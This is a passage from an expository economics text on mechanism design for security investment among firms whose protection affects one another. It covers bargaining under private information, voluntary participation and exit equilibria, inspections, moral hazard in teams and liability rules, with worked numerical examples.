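In a simple game, each firm names a price for firm 1 to install the patch. If firm 2's price is higher, firm 1 installs it and firm 2 pays the average of the two prices. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, firm 1 asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25,000 dollars, and firm 2 offers two thirds of its benefit plus 8,333 dollars. If the cost is 30,000 dollars and the benefit is 60,000, firm 1 asks for 45,000 and firm 2 offers 48,333, so firm 1 installs the patch. If the benefit is only 50,000, firm 2 offers 41,667, so firm 1 doesn't install the patch and the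 firms miss a joint gain of 20,000 dollars.

A private operator running the scheme for profit would install the patch even less often, only when the benefit exceeded the cost by at least 50,000 dollars. The expected gain would fall to 8,333 dollars, and the operator would keep half of it.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the possible costs and benefits to overlap. If the benefit were certain to exceed 60,000 dollars and the cost were certain to be below 40,000, a fixed price of 50,000 would always lead to the right decision. The theorem also requires every value in each range to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which each side has only two possible values. For example, if the patch's cost were either 10,000 or 40,000 dollars and its benefit either 0 or 30,000, a fixed price of 20,000 would always lead to the right decision.

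The theorem also relies on each firm's total cost being linear in money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, nevertheless treats the theorem as the reason private information seriously hinders negotiation, even when the parties can pay each other.

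The theorem applies to firms that already know their own costs and benefits when they decide whether to join. If the two firms instead sign up before they learn the cost and benefit of a particular patch, the expected-externality mechanism gives firm 1 an average gain of 33,333 dollars and firm 2 an average loss of 16,667 dollars. A fixed payment of 25,000 dollars from firm 1 to firm 2 would give each an expected gain of 8,333 dollars. A trade association could therefore do better by signing members up for several years of patches than by negotiating over each one, if it could hold them to the agreement.

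In the patch example, a firm that refuses to take part gets nothing, because firm 1 has no reason to install the patch by itself. In larger security games, refusing is more attractive, so persuading a firm to take part is harder than the theorem suggests.

### Many firms

The loss is modest with two firms but can grow quickly with the number of firms. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. If each participant's value is private and independent of the others', the probability that the group says yes when yes is efficient goes to zero as the number of participants grows.

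Suppose ten firms could install a shared traffic filter for 400,000 dollars, or 40,000 each. Each firm's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 dollars, and any firm can veto the plan. The firms' total benefit exceeds the cost 86 percent of the time. But firms will understate their benefits unless they keep some of the gain, and this limits what the scheme can raise. When the filter is installed, a firm with benefit b can contribute on average at most 2b − 100,000 dollars. To raise 40,000 per firm, the average benefit must be at least 70,000 dollars over the occasions when the firms install the filter, so they can install it at most 3.4 percent of the time. With a hundred firms and the same cost per firm, the average benefit is nearly always close to 50,000 dollars, so the firms would almost never install the filter.

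In a large group, one firm's report hardly affects whether the filter is provided, so a firm that would benefit a lot can claim a low benefit and still expect to get the filter. The scheme then cannot charge that firm much more than it would charge one that hardly benefits.

This argument depends on the firms' values being independent, but firms that run the same software face the same flaws, so one firm's exposure is evidence about another's. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how much correlation can change the result, using a plant that needs the consent of everyone it pollutes. Each person privately knows their own harm, but the harms are correlated, so after hearing from all but one of them, the government can predict the last person's harm better than any individual can predict anyone else's.

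In the simplest version, people suffer either high or low harm, and the government pays those who report high harm only if everyone reports it. A person with low harm thinks it very unlikely that everyone else suffers high harm, so they expect to gain little by lying. As the group grows, the cost of keeping people honest goes to zero, and the plant operates whenever it should. The government never has to take money from anyone, but its budget balances only on average and its payments can be very large. People could also collude, since everyone would be paid if they all agreed to report high harm.

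### Private information about danger to others

So far, each firm has known its own costs and losses. Now suppose firm 2 does not know how much the patch is worth to it, because the benefit depends on how dangerous firm 1's network is. Firm 1 knows both the cost of the patch, c, and the danger, d, which is the loss firm 2 would suffer without the patch. As before, each is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100,000 dollars. The patch is worth installing if d is greater than c.

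If the regulator offers firm 1 a payment for installing the patch, firm 1 accepts whenever the payment exceeds c, however dangerous its network is. A menu of payments and patching decisions doesn't help. Danger does not affect firm 1's own costs, so a dangerous firm and a harmless one with the same c rank every option in the same way. The regulator could set payments that left both firms indifferent between patching and not patching, and then neither would lose by reporting its danger truthfully. But if c were slightly lower, both would strictly prefer to patch, and if it were slightly higher, both would strictly prefer not to.

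The regulator's best offer is the average danger, 50,000 dollars. Firm 1 then patches if its cost is below that amount, and the expected gain is 12,500 dollars instead of 16,667. The regulator loses a quarter of the gain even if taxpayers cover any deficit and firms have no right to refuse.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, analyse the general problem and find that an efficient scheme exists only if a firm's private information affects its own interests and the group's in compatible ways. The working-paper version, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), proves that no efficient scheme with honest reports exists if some participant has relevant information that affects only others. The proof assumes that participants' information is independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption. They suspect that correlation would allow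 some exceptions, but the known schemes that exploit it can require unlimited payments.

They add that even a very slight dependence on others' information can rule out full efficiency. But the loss can be small. If the danger in the example could only lie between 45,000 and 55,000 dollars, an offer of 50,000 would lose the regulator an average of 42 dollars. A regulator therefore gains most from learning about danger where firms differ widely in the harm they could do.

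Firms may not need to report their risks if one number describes both a firm's own risk and the danger it poses to others. Suppose a patch costs firm 1 40,000 dollars. If firm 1's network has weakness s, between 0 and 1, the patch saves firm 1 20,000 · s dollars and firm 2 60,000 · s dollars. The patch is worth installing if s is above one half, and a payment of 30,000 dollars makes firm 1 install it in exactly those cases, without having to report s. La's network tax also relies on this link between a firm's own risk and the danger it poses.

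The same method fails if the most dangerous firms have the least to gain. Suppose the patch instead saves 20,000 · (1 − s) dollars for firm 1, perhaps because attackers who use its servers against others leave its own data alone. The patch is still socially worth installing only if s is above one half. But a payment now attracts the least dangerous firms first, so no payment attracts only the dangerous ones.

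### Settling up after the losses

A regulator cannot get a firm to reveal the danger it poses with payments that ignore the consequences, but the regulator can wait to see the consequences before setting the payments. Claudio Mezzetti proposed a two-stage scheme for doing this in 2004. In the first stage, the participants report their information and the regulator makes the decision. In the second, after seeing how the decision turned out for them, the participants report their results, and the regulator sets payments based on those reports.

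In the patch example, the regulator could charge firm 1 whatever loss firm 2 reports. Without the patch, firm 1 would expect to pay d, so it would install the patch exactly when d is greater than c. This gives firm 1 the right incentive because it bears the harm that only it could foresee. Firm 2's payment must not depend on the loss it reports, or it would exaggerate. But then firm 2 has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so even a small bribe from firm 1 could persuade it to report no loss.

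The scheme also requires losses to appear before payments are final. An attack that happens once in twenty years may never occur during a contract, and firm 1 would then pay nothing despite the risk. A firm that cares only about averages would still make the right choice, but one that could not pay for a large loss would take too little care.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) study trade between two traders whose values depend on each other's information. They report that under Mezzetti's scheme, honesty in both stages is an equilibrium, the decision is efficient and the budget balances exactly. They then ask whether both traders would agree to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2025) identifies a condition on how the values depend on each other under which a two-stage scheme allows voluntary trade that is approximately efficient. It also characterises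 when such trade can be exactly efficient.

*Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite) uses the two stages differently, without waiting for any losses. The regulator first collects the information that affects several participants at once and reveals it to all of them. Each participant then knows its own value, so the regulator can use Groves payments in the second stage. This works with small adjustments to the payments if each participant's information adds little to what the others know together. Hundreds of firms reporting a worldwide attack could meet this condition because no single report would matter much, but a firm that alone knows attackers control its servers would not.

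## Keeping firms in a scheme they may leave

Under the balanced subsidy, each of the three identical firms is 15,343 dollars a year better off than with no scheme. Each would do better still by leaving, because the other two would keep buying security that also protects the firm that left. A regulator that cannot compel firms to join therefore has to know what a firm could get outside the scheme, and that amount limits how much money the scheme can raise.

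### What a firm gains by leaving

Naghizadeh and Liu use the term "exit equilibrium" for the outcome after one firm leaves the scheme. The remaining firms invest to minimise their joint cost, the firm that left invests to minimise its own cost, and neither side can gain by changing its investment alone. The firm that left no longer pays or receives transfers. With full information, the remaining firms can predict how it will respond to their investments.

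In the example, a unit costs 200,000 dollars and protects its buyer twice as much as it protects either of the others. If firm 1 leaves, it buys security until its expected loss falls to 100,000 dollars, as it would with no scheme. Firms 2 and 3 also count the savings to each other, so they continue until each expects to lose 66,667 dollars. If x is the leaver's investment and y is that of each remaining firm, then

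2x + 2y = ln(10) and x + 3y = ln(15)

| | Units bought by firm 1 | Units bought by firm 2 or 3 | Total cost of firm 1 (dollars) | Total cost of firm 2 or 3 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0.576 | 0.576 | 215,129 | 215,129 |
| All three in the scheme | 0.749 | 0.749 | 199,787 | 199,787 |
| Firm 1 leaves | 0.373 | 0.778 | 174,583 | 222,342 |

Firm 1 saves $25,204 by leaving. It halves its security spending, and the other two firms partly make up for this by buying slightly more security.

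To keep all three firms in, the regulator has to pay each at least 25,204 dollars, or 75,612 in total, and it cannot collect that money from anyone in the group. The scheme saves the group 46,028 dollars compared with no scheme. If taxpayers supply the money, the scheme is worthwhile only if raising each tax dollar costs the economy less than about 61 cents on top of the dollar itself.

Earlier examples used fixed side payments to pass a weaker test that compares the scheme only with having no scheme. The table adds what each firm would pay after leaving.

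| | No scheme (dollars) | In the balanced scheme (dollars) | After leaving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical firms, each | 215,129 | 199,787 | 174,583 |
| Smaller firm 1 or 2 | 17,843 | 16,208 | 13,443 |
| Smaller firm 3 | 17,036 | 14,880 | 12,170 |
| Firm 1, which runs a shared system | 521,888 | 461,795 | 521,888 |
| Firm 2 or 3, which relies on that system | 200,000 | 139,907 | 100,000 |

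Every firm gains from the scheme, but every firm except the one that runs the shared system would gain more by leaving. Nobody else can invest in that system, so if the firm that runs it leaves, its payoff is the same as with no scheme.

The security version of the pivotal mechanism keeps every firm in by paying each one the amount by which its exit would raise the others' costs. In the example with identical firms, it pays each firm 45,112 dollars and runs a deficit of 135,335 dollars. No firm ever gains by leaving, because the payment makes it bear the whole change in social cost, and social cost is lowest at the optimum. For the same reason, the mechanism pays more than is needed to keep firms in. Firm 1's exit would raise social cost by 19,908 dollars, and each firm receives that much more than it needs to stay.

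### The limit on what firms will pay

The same reasoning applies to any scheme, whatever its rules. Firm i stays only if its transfer satisfies

t_i ≤ (firm i's cost at its exit equilibrium) − (firm i's cost at x*)

with both costs calculated before transfers. Adding up these limits gives the most that a voluntary scheme can collect. If the sum is negative, the regulator has to put in money.

Naghizadeh and Liu use this to prove that no transfer scheme can guarantee optimal investment, voluntary participation and a weakly balanced budget in every security game, a result they had announced in *Budget balance or voluntary participation?* (2014). A scheme may still meet all three goals in some games, but a regulator who doesn't know which game the firms are playing has no scheme that is guaranteed to do so. The proof consists of two families of games in which the sum is negative.

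#### The star

One firm sits at the centre of a network, and N − 1 outer firms connect only to it. A unit of security bought by the centre protects every firm equally, while one bought by an outer firm protects only that firm and the centre. Each firm pays c for every unit it buys, and a firm with z units of protection expects to lose exp(−z). We take c to be below 1 so that some security is worth buying.

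At the optimum only the centre invests, because its investment protects the most firms. It buys ln(N/c) units of security, and every firm's expected loss is c/N.

If the centre leaves, the outer firms cannot protect one another, so each looks after itself. The centre buys ln(1/c) units for its own sake, which is enough for the outer firms to buy nothing. Its expected loss rises from c/N to c, but it buys ln(N) fewer units. The most it would pay to stay is

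c − c/N − c · ln(N)

If an outer firm leaves, the centre invests on behalf of the N − 1 remaining firms, and the leaver expects to lose c/(N − 1). An outer firm would therefore pay at most c/(N − 1) − c/N to stay, and the N − 1 outer firms together would pay at most c/N. The total for all firms is

c · (1 − ln(N))

This total is negative for three or more firms, since ln(3) is about 1.099. The same is true if the risk function is 1/z instead of the exponential.

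With three firms, the proof assumes that the centre buys the protection after an outer firm leaves. The remaining outer firm could protect the pair equally well, in which case the leaver would get no protection from the pair and would have a strong reason to stay. With four or more firms, this cannot happen because the centre always protects more members than an outer firm does. There is also a second equilibrium after the centre leaves, in which every outer firm protects itself and the centre buys nothing. This strengthens the result because it makes leaving even more attractive to the centre.

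The shared system, in which only firm 1 can invest, unambiguously gives the same total. Firm 1 would have to receive at least 86,389 dollars to invest optimally rather than leave. Firms 2 and 3 would each pay at most 33,333 dollars to stay, so the scheme is short by 19,722 dollars, which is 200,000 · (ln(3) − 1).

#### An earlier example

In 2013, Naghizadeh and Liu gave an example of a firm that prefers to leave the externality mechanism. Every firm's risk depends on total investment, and the firm with the lowest unit cost makes all of that investment, even after it leaves. They conclude that this firm gains by leaving if its unit cost c is at least e, or about 2.72 times the loss it faces with no security. But they give its investment after leaving as −ln(c), which is negative at such a cost. At any cost for which the investment is positive, the firm does better by staying.

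The conclusion does hold when the leaver free-rides. Suppose three firms each expect to lose 1,000,000 · exp(−(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)) dollars and have unit costs of 200,000, 220,000 and 240,000 dollars. In the scheme, firm 1 buys all the security, and its total cost after compensation is 247,203 dollars. If it leaves, firm 2 buys 2.207 units to protect itself and firm 3. Firm 1 then buys nothing and expects to lose 110,000 dollars.

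#### The weakest link

The other family of games approximates a network in which every firm's risk depends on the smallest investment. Naghizadeh and Liu replace the minimum with a smooth function, so that firm i's expected loss is

(exp(−ρx_1) + ... + exp(−ρx_N))^(1/ρ)

A larger ρ brings this closer to the true weakest link. At the optimum each firm expects to lose c. At the exit equilibrium the expected loss is 2c, but the leaver invests less, and the most a firm would pay to stay is

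c · (1 − (ln(N) + (ρ − 1) · ln(2))/ρ)

This is negative when N exceeds e^ρ · 2^(1−ρ), so a deficit is certain from 10 firms at ρ = 5, from 44 at ρ = 10 and from 926 at ρ = 20. The threshold rises as ρ grows and the model approaches the true weakest link. With the number of firms fixed, each would eventually pay up to about 0.31c to stay in as ρ grows, because a firm that neglects its own security exposes itself along with everyone else. Below the threshold, the externality mechanism balances the budget and keeps every firm in, whereas the pivotal mechanism runs a deficit with any number of firms.

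### When all three goals are within reach

Naghizadeh and Liu vary how much firms rely on their own investment to find games in which a scheme can succeed. In their main case, N identical firms each get *a* units of protection from each unit they invest and one unit from each unit another firm invests. If *a* is greater than 1, every firm gains by leaving a scheme without net transfers. Each firm would therefore need a payment to stay, so no balanced scheme could keep them all. This result applies to the three identical firms, for which *a* = 2.

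If a is below 1, success depends on which exit equilibrium follows. Suppose three firms store one another's backups, a unit of security costs 120,000 dollars, and

f_i(x) = 1,000,000 · exp(−x_i − 2 · the sum of the others' x_j)

At the optimum, each firm buys 0.746 units and has a total cost of $113,513. Three outcomes are possible if firm 1 leaves.

| | Units bought by firm 1 | Units bought by firm 2 or 3 | Total cost of firm 1 (dollars) | Total cost of firm 2 or 3 (dollars) |
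|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 buys nothing | 0 | 1.073 | 13,680 | 168,755 |
| All three buy | 1.303 | 0.204 | 276,353 | 64,520 |
| Only firm 1 buys | 2.120 | 0 | 374,432 | 14,400 |

Firm 1 stays without any payment if it expects to be the only buyer or expects all three firms to buy. The pivotal mechanism would then produce a surplus, charging each firm 97,986 dollars if all three would buy and 198,226 dollars if only the firm that leaves would buy. If firm 1 expects to buy nothing, it leaves. All three equilibria exist whenever a unit costs less than 333,333 dollars, so the costs and risks do not determine which one the firms reach.

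The adjustment process that Naghizadeh and Liu use to interpret equilibrium favours the bad case, in which firm 1 buys no security. When firm 1 leaves, the other firms are still buying 0.746 units each. Firm 1's expected loss with no security of its own is then about 50,600 dollars, so it has no reason to buy security at 120,000 dollars a unit. The others respond by raising their investment to 1.073 units each, and firm 1 still buys nothing.

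The equilibrium in which all three firms buy is unstable. If firms 2 and 3 each buy 0.01 units more, firm 1 cuts its investment by 0.04 units, and firms 2 and 3 respond by adding about 0.027 units each, so the firms keep moving further from that equilibrium. To reach the equilibrium in which only firm 1 buys, firms 2 and 3 would have to stop investing and wait for firm 1 to increase its investment.

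In a mixed network too, a firm's decision to stay depends on what it expects to happen if it leaves. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated ten firms, eight that relied mainly on their own security and two that relied mainly on the others'. When a unit of a reliant firm's own investment protected it only a tenth as much as a unit of another firm's, one possible equilibrium after it left was that it paid heavily to protect itself while the rest invested nothing. This prospect kept the reliant firms in the externality mechanism and gave the pivotal mechanism a surplus. The eight self-reliant firms stayed in the externality mechanism only if they would have had to keep investing after leaving. When the reliant firms' own units protected them nine tenths as much as others' units, they could free-ride whether they stayed or left, and both mechanisms failed.

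Both also fail when one firm's investment matters most to everybody. The other firms invest nothing in security whether they stay in the scheme or leave, and they would rather accept a little less protection than pay their share.

In these simulations, identical firms that rely mainly on themselves gain less from leaving when unit costs are lower, self-reliance is greater or the network is smaller. These changes also reduce the price of anarchy, so firms are easiest to keep in the scheme where it is least useful. When the three-firm example grows to ten firms, the gain from leaving rises from 25,204 to 61,467 dollars per firm, and the price of anarchy rises too.

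### Whether the others would carry on

The exit equilibrium assumes that the remaining firms keep the scheme going, which is doubtful in the three-firm example. After firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 each pay $222,342, which is $7,213 more than they would with no scheme. Their cooperation helps firm 1, which responds by cutting its own spending. Even if firms 2 and 3 could announce their investments first and allow for firm 1's response, their best choice would be 0.576 units each, the same amount they would buy with no scheme.

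Either remaining firm would therefore gain by ending the scheme. A firm that foresees this would not leave, because it would expect to pay 215,129 dollars in the end, more than the 199,787 it pays as a member. All three firms would leave if the scheme were certain to continue, but they would stay if it would collapse without them.

This protection weakens as the group grows. The table shows the outcome for ten firms when some form a scheme and the rest stay out. With no scheme, each firm pays 141,865 dollars.

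| Members | Total cost of each member (dollars) | Total cost of each outsider (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91,042 | |
| 9 | 98,240 | 29,575 |
| 7 | 117,222 | 39,646 |
| 6 | 130,153 | 47,480 |
| 5 | 146,707 | 58,758 |

If one of the ten firms leaves, the other nine still do much better than with no scheme, so the leaver can count on them to continue. This remains true until six members are left. If one of the six leaves, the remaining five would be better off with no scheme, and smaller groups do no better, so the scheme would break up. A member of the six that foresees this stays, because it pays 130,153 dollars in the scheme and would pay 141,865 dollars if the scheme broke up.

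The resulting scheme has six members and four free-riders, and achieves 88 percent of the possible saving. It depends on firms looking ahead, because a member that expected the other five to carry on would leave and pay only 58,758 dollars. The calculation also does not determine which four firms stay out, and each firm would want to be one of them.

### Participation as a game

Saijo and Yamato (1999) study this choice for public goods in general in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*. They add a first stage to the usual theory, in which everyone decides whether to join the mechanism. Those who join then take part, knowing who else joined. They find that in some cases everyone joining is not an equilibrium.

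*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) extends the result to every mechanism that leads to Lindahl prices, as the externality mechanism does. In one example, two people value y units of a public good at 2 · ln(y) and 3 · ln(y), and each unit costs 1. If both take part, they buy 5 units, and the first pays 2 and the second pays 3. If the first stays out, the second buys only 3 units. The first then saves 2 and loses only 2 · ln(5/3), or about 1.02, in benefits.

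They prove that in every group with values of this form, at least one person gains by staying out. If the group contains two or more people of each type, everyone gains by staying out. In their model, outsiders cannot buy any of the good for themselves, whereas a firm that leaves a security scheme can still protect its own systems.

Whether a person joins also depends on how many others they expect to stay out. When participants are identical, a person in a group of ten joins only if they expect that, should they stay out, at least six of the other nine will too. In a group of a hundred, the threshold is 63 of the other 99. In a large group, a threat to dissolve the scheme therefore works only if each person expects about 63 percent or more of the others to stay out if they do.

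Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, study identical people who cannot agree on who stays out of a mechanism, so each joins with some probability. They compare mechanisms that are efficient for those who join with one in which members choose their own contributions to a public good. In a two-person example, each person joins the efficient mechanism with probability 0.95 and the simpler one with probability 0.90. Both probabilities fall as the group grows, but the probability of joining the efficient mechanism falls further. When the group is large enough and its members value the good highly, the simpler mechanism provides more of it and leaves everyone better off on average. A security regulator who cannot compel firms to join might therefore do better with a mechanism that aims for less than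 full efficiency.

The problem is less severe for all-or-nothing projects. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast Saijo and Yamato's result with work on such projects, where some equilibria are efficient. Suppose a shared filter costs 300,000 dollars and is worth 120,000 to each of ten firms. Three firms can pay 100,000 each and gain 20,000. If one of them withdraws, the other two would have to pay 150,000 each, more than the filter is worth to them, so they cancel it. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay, and the filter goes ahead although seven firms pay nothing. When investment is continuous, a withdrawal does not force the remaining firms to cancel, because they can always buy a little less.

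### Ways to make firms stay

#### Compulsion

*Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* studies mechanisms whose participants can withhold their payments, and concludes that coercion is necessary for good outcomes. In its model, if each person's resources shrink in proportion as the group grows, the outcomes that nobody would abandon approach providing none of the public good.

Firms may welcome a compulsory scheme if it lowers their costs. Each of the three identical firms pays 15,343 dollars less under a compulsory balanced scheme than with no scheme, so all three could vote for a law that removes their right to leave. The case for compulsion is weaker when firms differ. Without side payments, the two firms that rely on the shared system would have to stay in an externality mechanism that leaves them worse off than no scheme.

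#### Benefits tied to membership

The regulator can instead offer something that firms lose when they leave. In the 2013 paper, Naghizadeh and Liu suggest product discounts for members as an alternative to a government mandate. In the three-firm example, the benefit must be worth at least $25,204 a year to each firm.

If the regulator buys each firm such a benefit at full price, it is in effect paying the subsidy, and the deficit returns. The approach works when one expenditure serves every member. A threat-warning service that costs 30,000 dollars to run and is worth 26,000 dollars to each of three firms would keep them all in the scheme if it were free. Charging each firm 10,000 dollars would cover the cost but cause them to leave. The regulator would have to find the remaining money elsewhere, or make the service worth at least 35,204 dollars to each firm so that they would stay despite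 the fee.

#### A threat to dissolve the scheme

Firms can sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. In the three-firm example, a firm that refuses then pays 215,129 dollars instead of 174,583, so signing is its best choice. The threat to drop the contract is credible because the other two firms would not want to continue without the one that refused. With ten firms, the threat is not credible because the other nine would want to write a new contract among themselves.

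The same difficulty arises in research on climate treaties. A project report in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, finds that requiring a minimum number of members before a treaty takes effect does not increase membership if countries can renegotiate after falling short. But renegotiation can also encourage participation. *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities* (Hirai and Shinohara, 2024) shows in a model that many players may join when members first provide a public good and then bargain with the non-members over its level.

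A milder threat is to assign the firm most tempted to leave a larger share of the work, so that its departure would reduce the total by more. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* has an example with two people, where the optimum costs 40. If each pays 20, the first person gains by withholding the money, because the good falls by only half. If the first pays 30 and the second 10, withholding cuts the good by three quarters, and the first person prefers to pay. This works only if the others do not make up the shortfall, and only a few members can carry an unusually large share. *Not It*, by McEvoy, reports an experiment on how people behave when they can opt out.

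#### Repeated play

Firms on a shared network usually deal with one another for years. Naghizadeh and Liu expect that a scheme could meet all three goals in a repeated game if the remaining firms punished one that left by moving to an equilibrium that is bad for it.

In the three-firm example, the firms could punish cheating or leaving by ending the scheme permanently. A firm that secretly cuts its investment for a year saves 19,315 dollars while the others still buy 0.749 units, but then pays 15,343 dollars a year more than it would have as a member. It does better to comply if it values a dollar next year at more than about 56 cents today. If it leaves openly and the others continue for one year before ending the scheme, it saves 25,204 dollars in that year, and the threshold rises to about 62 cents.

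The punishment also costs the other two firms 15,343 dollars a year each, so they would be tempted to forgive the leaver and restart the scheme, and the threat does little to deter a firm that expects this. The threat also works only if the others notice a cut in investment quickly, since a firm that could hide it for several years would gain several times as much before the punishment began.

Formal rules can make a scheme less reliant on such threats. İriş's *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game* models players who agree on two levels of contribution. A contract enforces the lower one, and only the prospect of future cooperation sustains the higher one. A security association could similarly enforce a basic standard by contract and rely on its members' continuing relationship to sustain investment above it.

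## Measuring investment and collecting the transfer

Most of the transfers described so far require the regulator to observe the investment x_i. Inspectors cannot measure security directly, so the regulator has to base the payment on invoices, inspection results or breach reports.

### Spending, controls or losses

Spending is the easiest measure of investment to observe. For the three identical firms, the right subsidy is half the price of a unit, so the regulator could refund half of each firm's security bill. It would have to check that the money bought security, and at a fair price. A firm that relabelled 100,000 dollars of its ordinary computing budget as security would collect 50,000 dollars, more than three times the 15,343 dollars per firm that the scheme can save. A supplier could also inflate its price and secretly return the difference to the firm.

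Inspecting a firm's controls, such as how quickly it installs software updates, comes closer to measuring x_i. But a firm can prepare for an inspection and relax afterwards, so inspections have to be unpredictable. If the regulator pays the balanced subsidy on the 0.749 units that a firm reports, the firm can gain at most 19,315 dollars a year by underinvesting, which it does by secretly buying only 0.402 units. If the regulator inspects each firm in one year out of ten, chosen at random, a fine of just over 193,150 dollars removes the gain. At 20,000 dollars per inspection, this costs an average of 2,000 dollars a year per firm, whereas yearly inspections would cost more than the scheme saves. Naghizadeh and Liu note that such methods work only if the authority can monitor accurately and credibly threaten punishment.

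Inspections also miss some of what protects a firm. Suppose security staff divide their time between installing updates, which an inspector can check, and watching for intruders, which the inspector cannot. A payment for updates draws staff away from watching. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the original source for this problem, and *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) works through two versions of it. In one, a worker splits a fixed amount of time between two tasks, and a reward for the measured task can leave the employer worse off than a flat wage. In the other, the worker would otherwise do neither task, so the reward displaces no unmeasured effort and does no harm. A subsidy for audited controls is therefore safest for firms that do almost nothing about security and riskiest for those that already have a good team.

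A payment based on losses avoids inspections, but losses are mostly a matter of luck. Suppose the loss in the example is a single breach costing 1 million dollars, so an expected loss of 50,000 dollars means a 5 percent chance of a breach each year. A firm that cuts its investment to 0.402 units doubles that chance to 10 percent. Over ten years, a firm with a 5 percent annual risk has a 60 percent chance of avoiding a breach, and the firm that cut its investment still has a 35 percent chance. Firms can also hide breaches. The regulator has to find out whether a breach happened, what it cost, and sometimes where it began.

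### Why firms cannot simply share their losses

Moral hazard arises when one party's effort affects others who cannot observe it. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which only the joint output is visible. If the members always share the whole output, no way of dividing it makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

In the security game, the joint result is the group's total loss. At the optimum, a firm that spends 1,000 dollars less on security raises the total loss by about 1,000 dollars. To deter this, its share of the loss has to rise by at least 1,000 dollars. The regulator cannot tell which firm made the cut, so it has to raise all three shares by that much. The firms would then pay 3,000 dollars more in total, although the loss has risen by only 1,000. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, which also covers rules under which a member's share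 jumps at some level of output.

In the example, sharing losses equally is worse than doing nothing. Each firm bears a third of every loss, including its own, and cuts its investment from 0.576 to 0.474 units. Its expected loss rises from $100,000 to $150,000, and its total cost rises from $215,129 to $244,856.

The problem disappears if an outsider can keep the extra money. Under the loss-based charge, each of the three firms bears the full $1,000 and the regulator keeps $2,000. Border describes another rule that works, in which each member receives a bonus larger than the cost of its effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. Holmstrom suggests that letting an outsider keep money gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the partners.

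A bonus of this kind suits security less well because breaches depend on chance. If breaches at the three firms are independent, then even when all three invest optimally, there is a 14 percent chance each year that at least one firm has a breach and all three lose their bonuses.

But as the earlier bribe example showed, whoever keeps the penalties may want the group to fail. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this is why such schemes are less common than direct monitoring, although they would save the cost of supervision. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, finds that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work for risk-averse members. A balanced contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes work instead, because they fear the punishment more than they value the chance of being the one who gains.

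#### Separate losses

Holmstrom's result concerns a single joint outcome, but a regulator can often record each firm's losses separately. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that balanced and efficient schemes generally exist when there are enough separate outcomes. For three firms that each choose one level of investment, the regulator needs at least two separate outcomes.

In the example, a firm that suffers a loss could pay each of the other two firms an amount equal to that loss. Firm 1 would then minimise

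3f_1(x) − f_2(x) − f_3(x) + 200,000 · x_1

If the others buy 0.749 units, firm 1's best choice is also 0.749 units. The budget always balances because each payment goes from one firm to another, and the regulator never has to measure investment. But a firm that lost 1 million dollars in a breach would owe another 2 million. It would have a strong incentive to hide it, and the other firms would profit from the breach.

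### Liability and due care

Payments based on losses usually take the legal form of liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its weak security does to others. Naghizadeh and Liu call liability theoretically attractive but costly, because it is hard to establish what caused the damage. "Cause" is also ambiguous. Rasmusen's textbook chapter gives the example of a car hitting a pedestrian, which either of them could have prevented. Similarly, if an intruder reaches firm 2 through firm 1's server, firm 1 could have secured the server and firm 2 could have restricted the connection. Economists often recommend placing the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The loss-based charge makes every firm pay for every loss, so the regulator does not have to decide who caused it, but the regulator is left with a large surplus.

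The charge gives firms less incentive to invest when they hide breaches. If the regulator learns of only half the breaches, each firm invests 0.677 units and the scheme achieves 85 percent of the possible saving. Doubling the charge to 2 million dollars per reported breach would restore the incentive, but the regulator would need to know what share of breaches firms hide, and the firms would need to be able to pay.

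Many could not. Suppose each of the three firms owns only 500,000 dollars, so a breach at any firm can cost it no more than that. The table ignores the small chance of two breaches in one year.

| Rule | Units per firm | Expected loss from breaches, per firm (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.402 | 200,000 |
| Loss-based charge | 0.576 | 100,000 |
| Charge only for firms that bought less than 0.749 units | 0.749 | 50,000 |

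With the loss-based charge, these firms invest only as much as richer firms would with no scheme. Rewards could replace the penalties they cannot pay because, as Rasmusen explains, incentives depend only on the difference between the good and bad outcomes. But a large enough bonus for each year without a breach would cost the regulator more than 400,000 dollars a year per firm. The firms could not fund the bonus themselves through an advance fee, because the fee would come out of the same 500,000 dollars.

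The last row of the table is a due-care rule, which Varian proposed for system reliability. After a breach, a firm pays only if its investment was below a set standard. Because a firm just below the standard can avoid a large payment by meeting it, the rule can work with much smaller penalties. If the firms can pay their debts, a charge of 15 percent of the others' losses is enough to make all three buy 0.749 units, and no firm pays anything in equilibrium.

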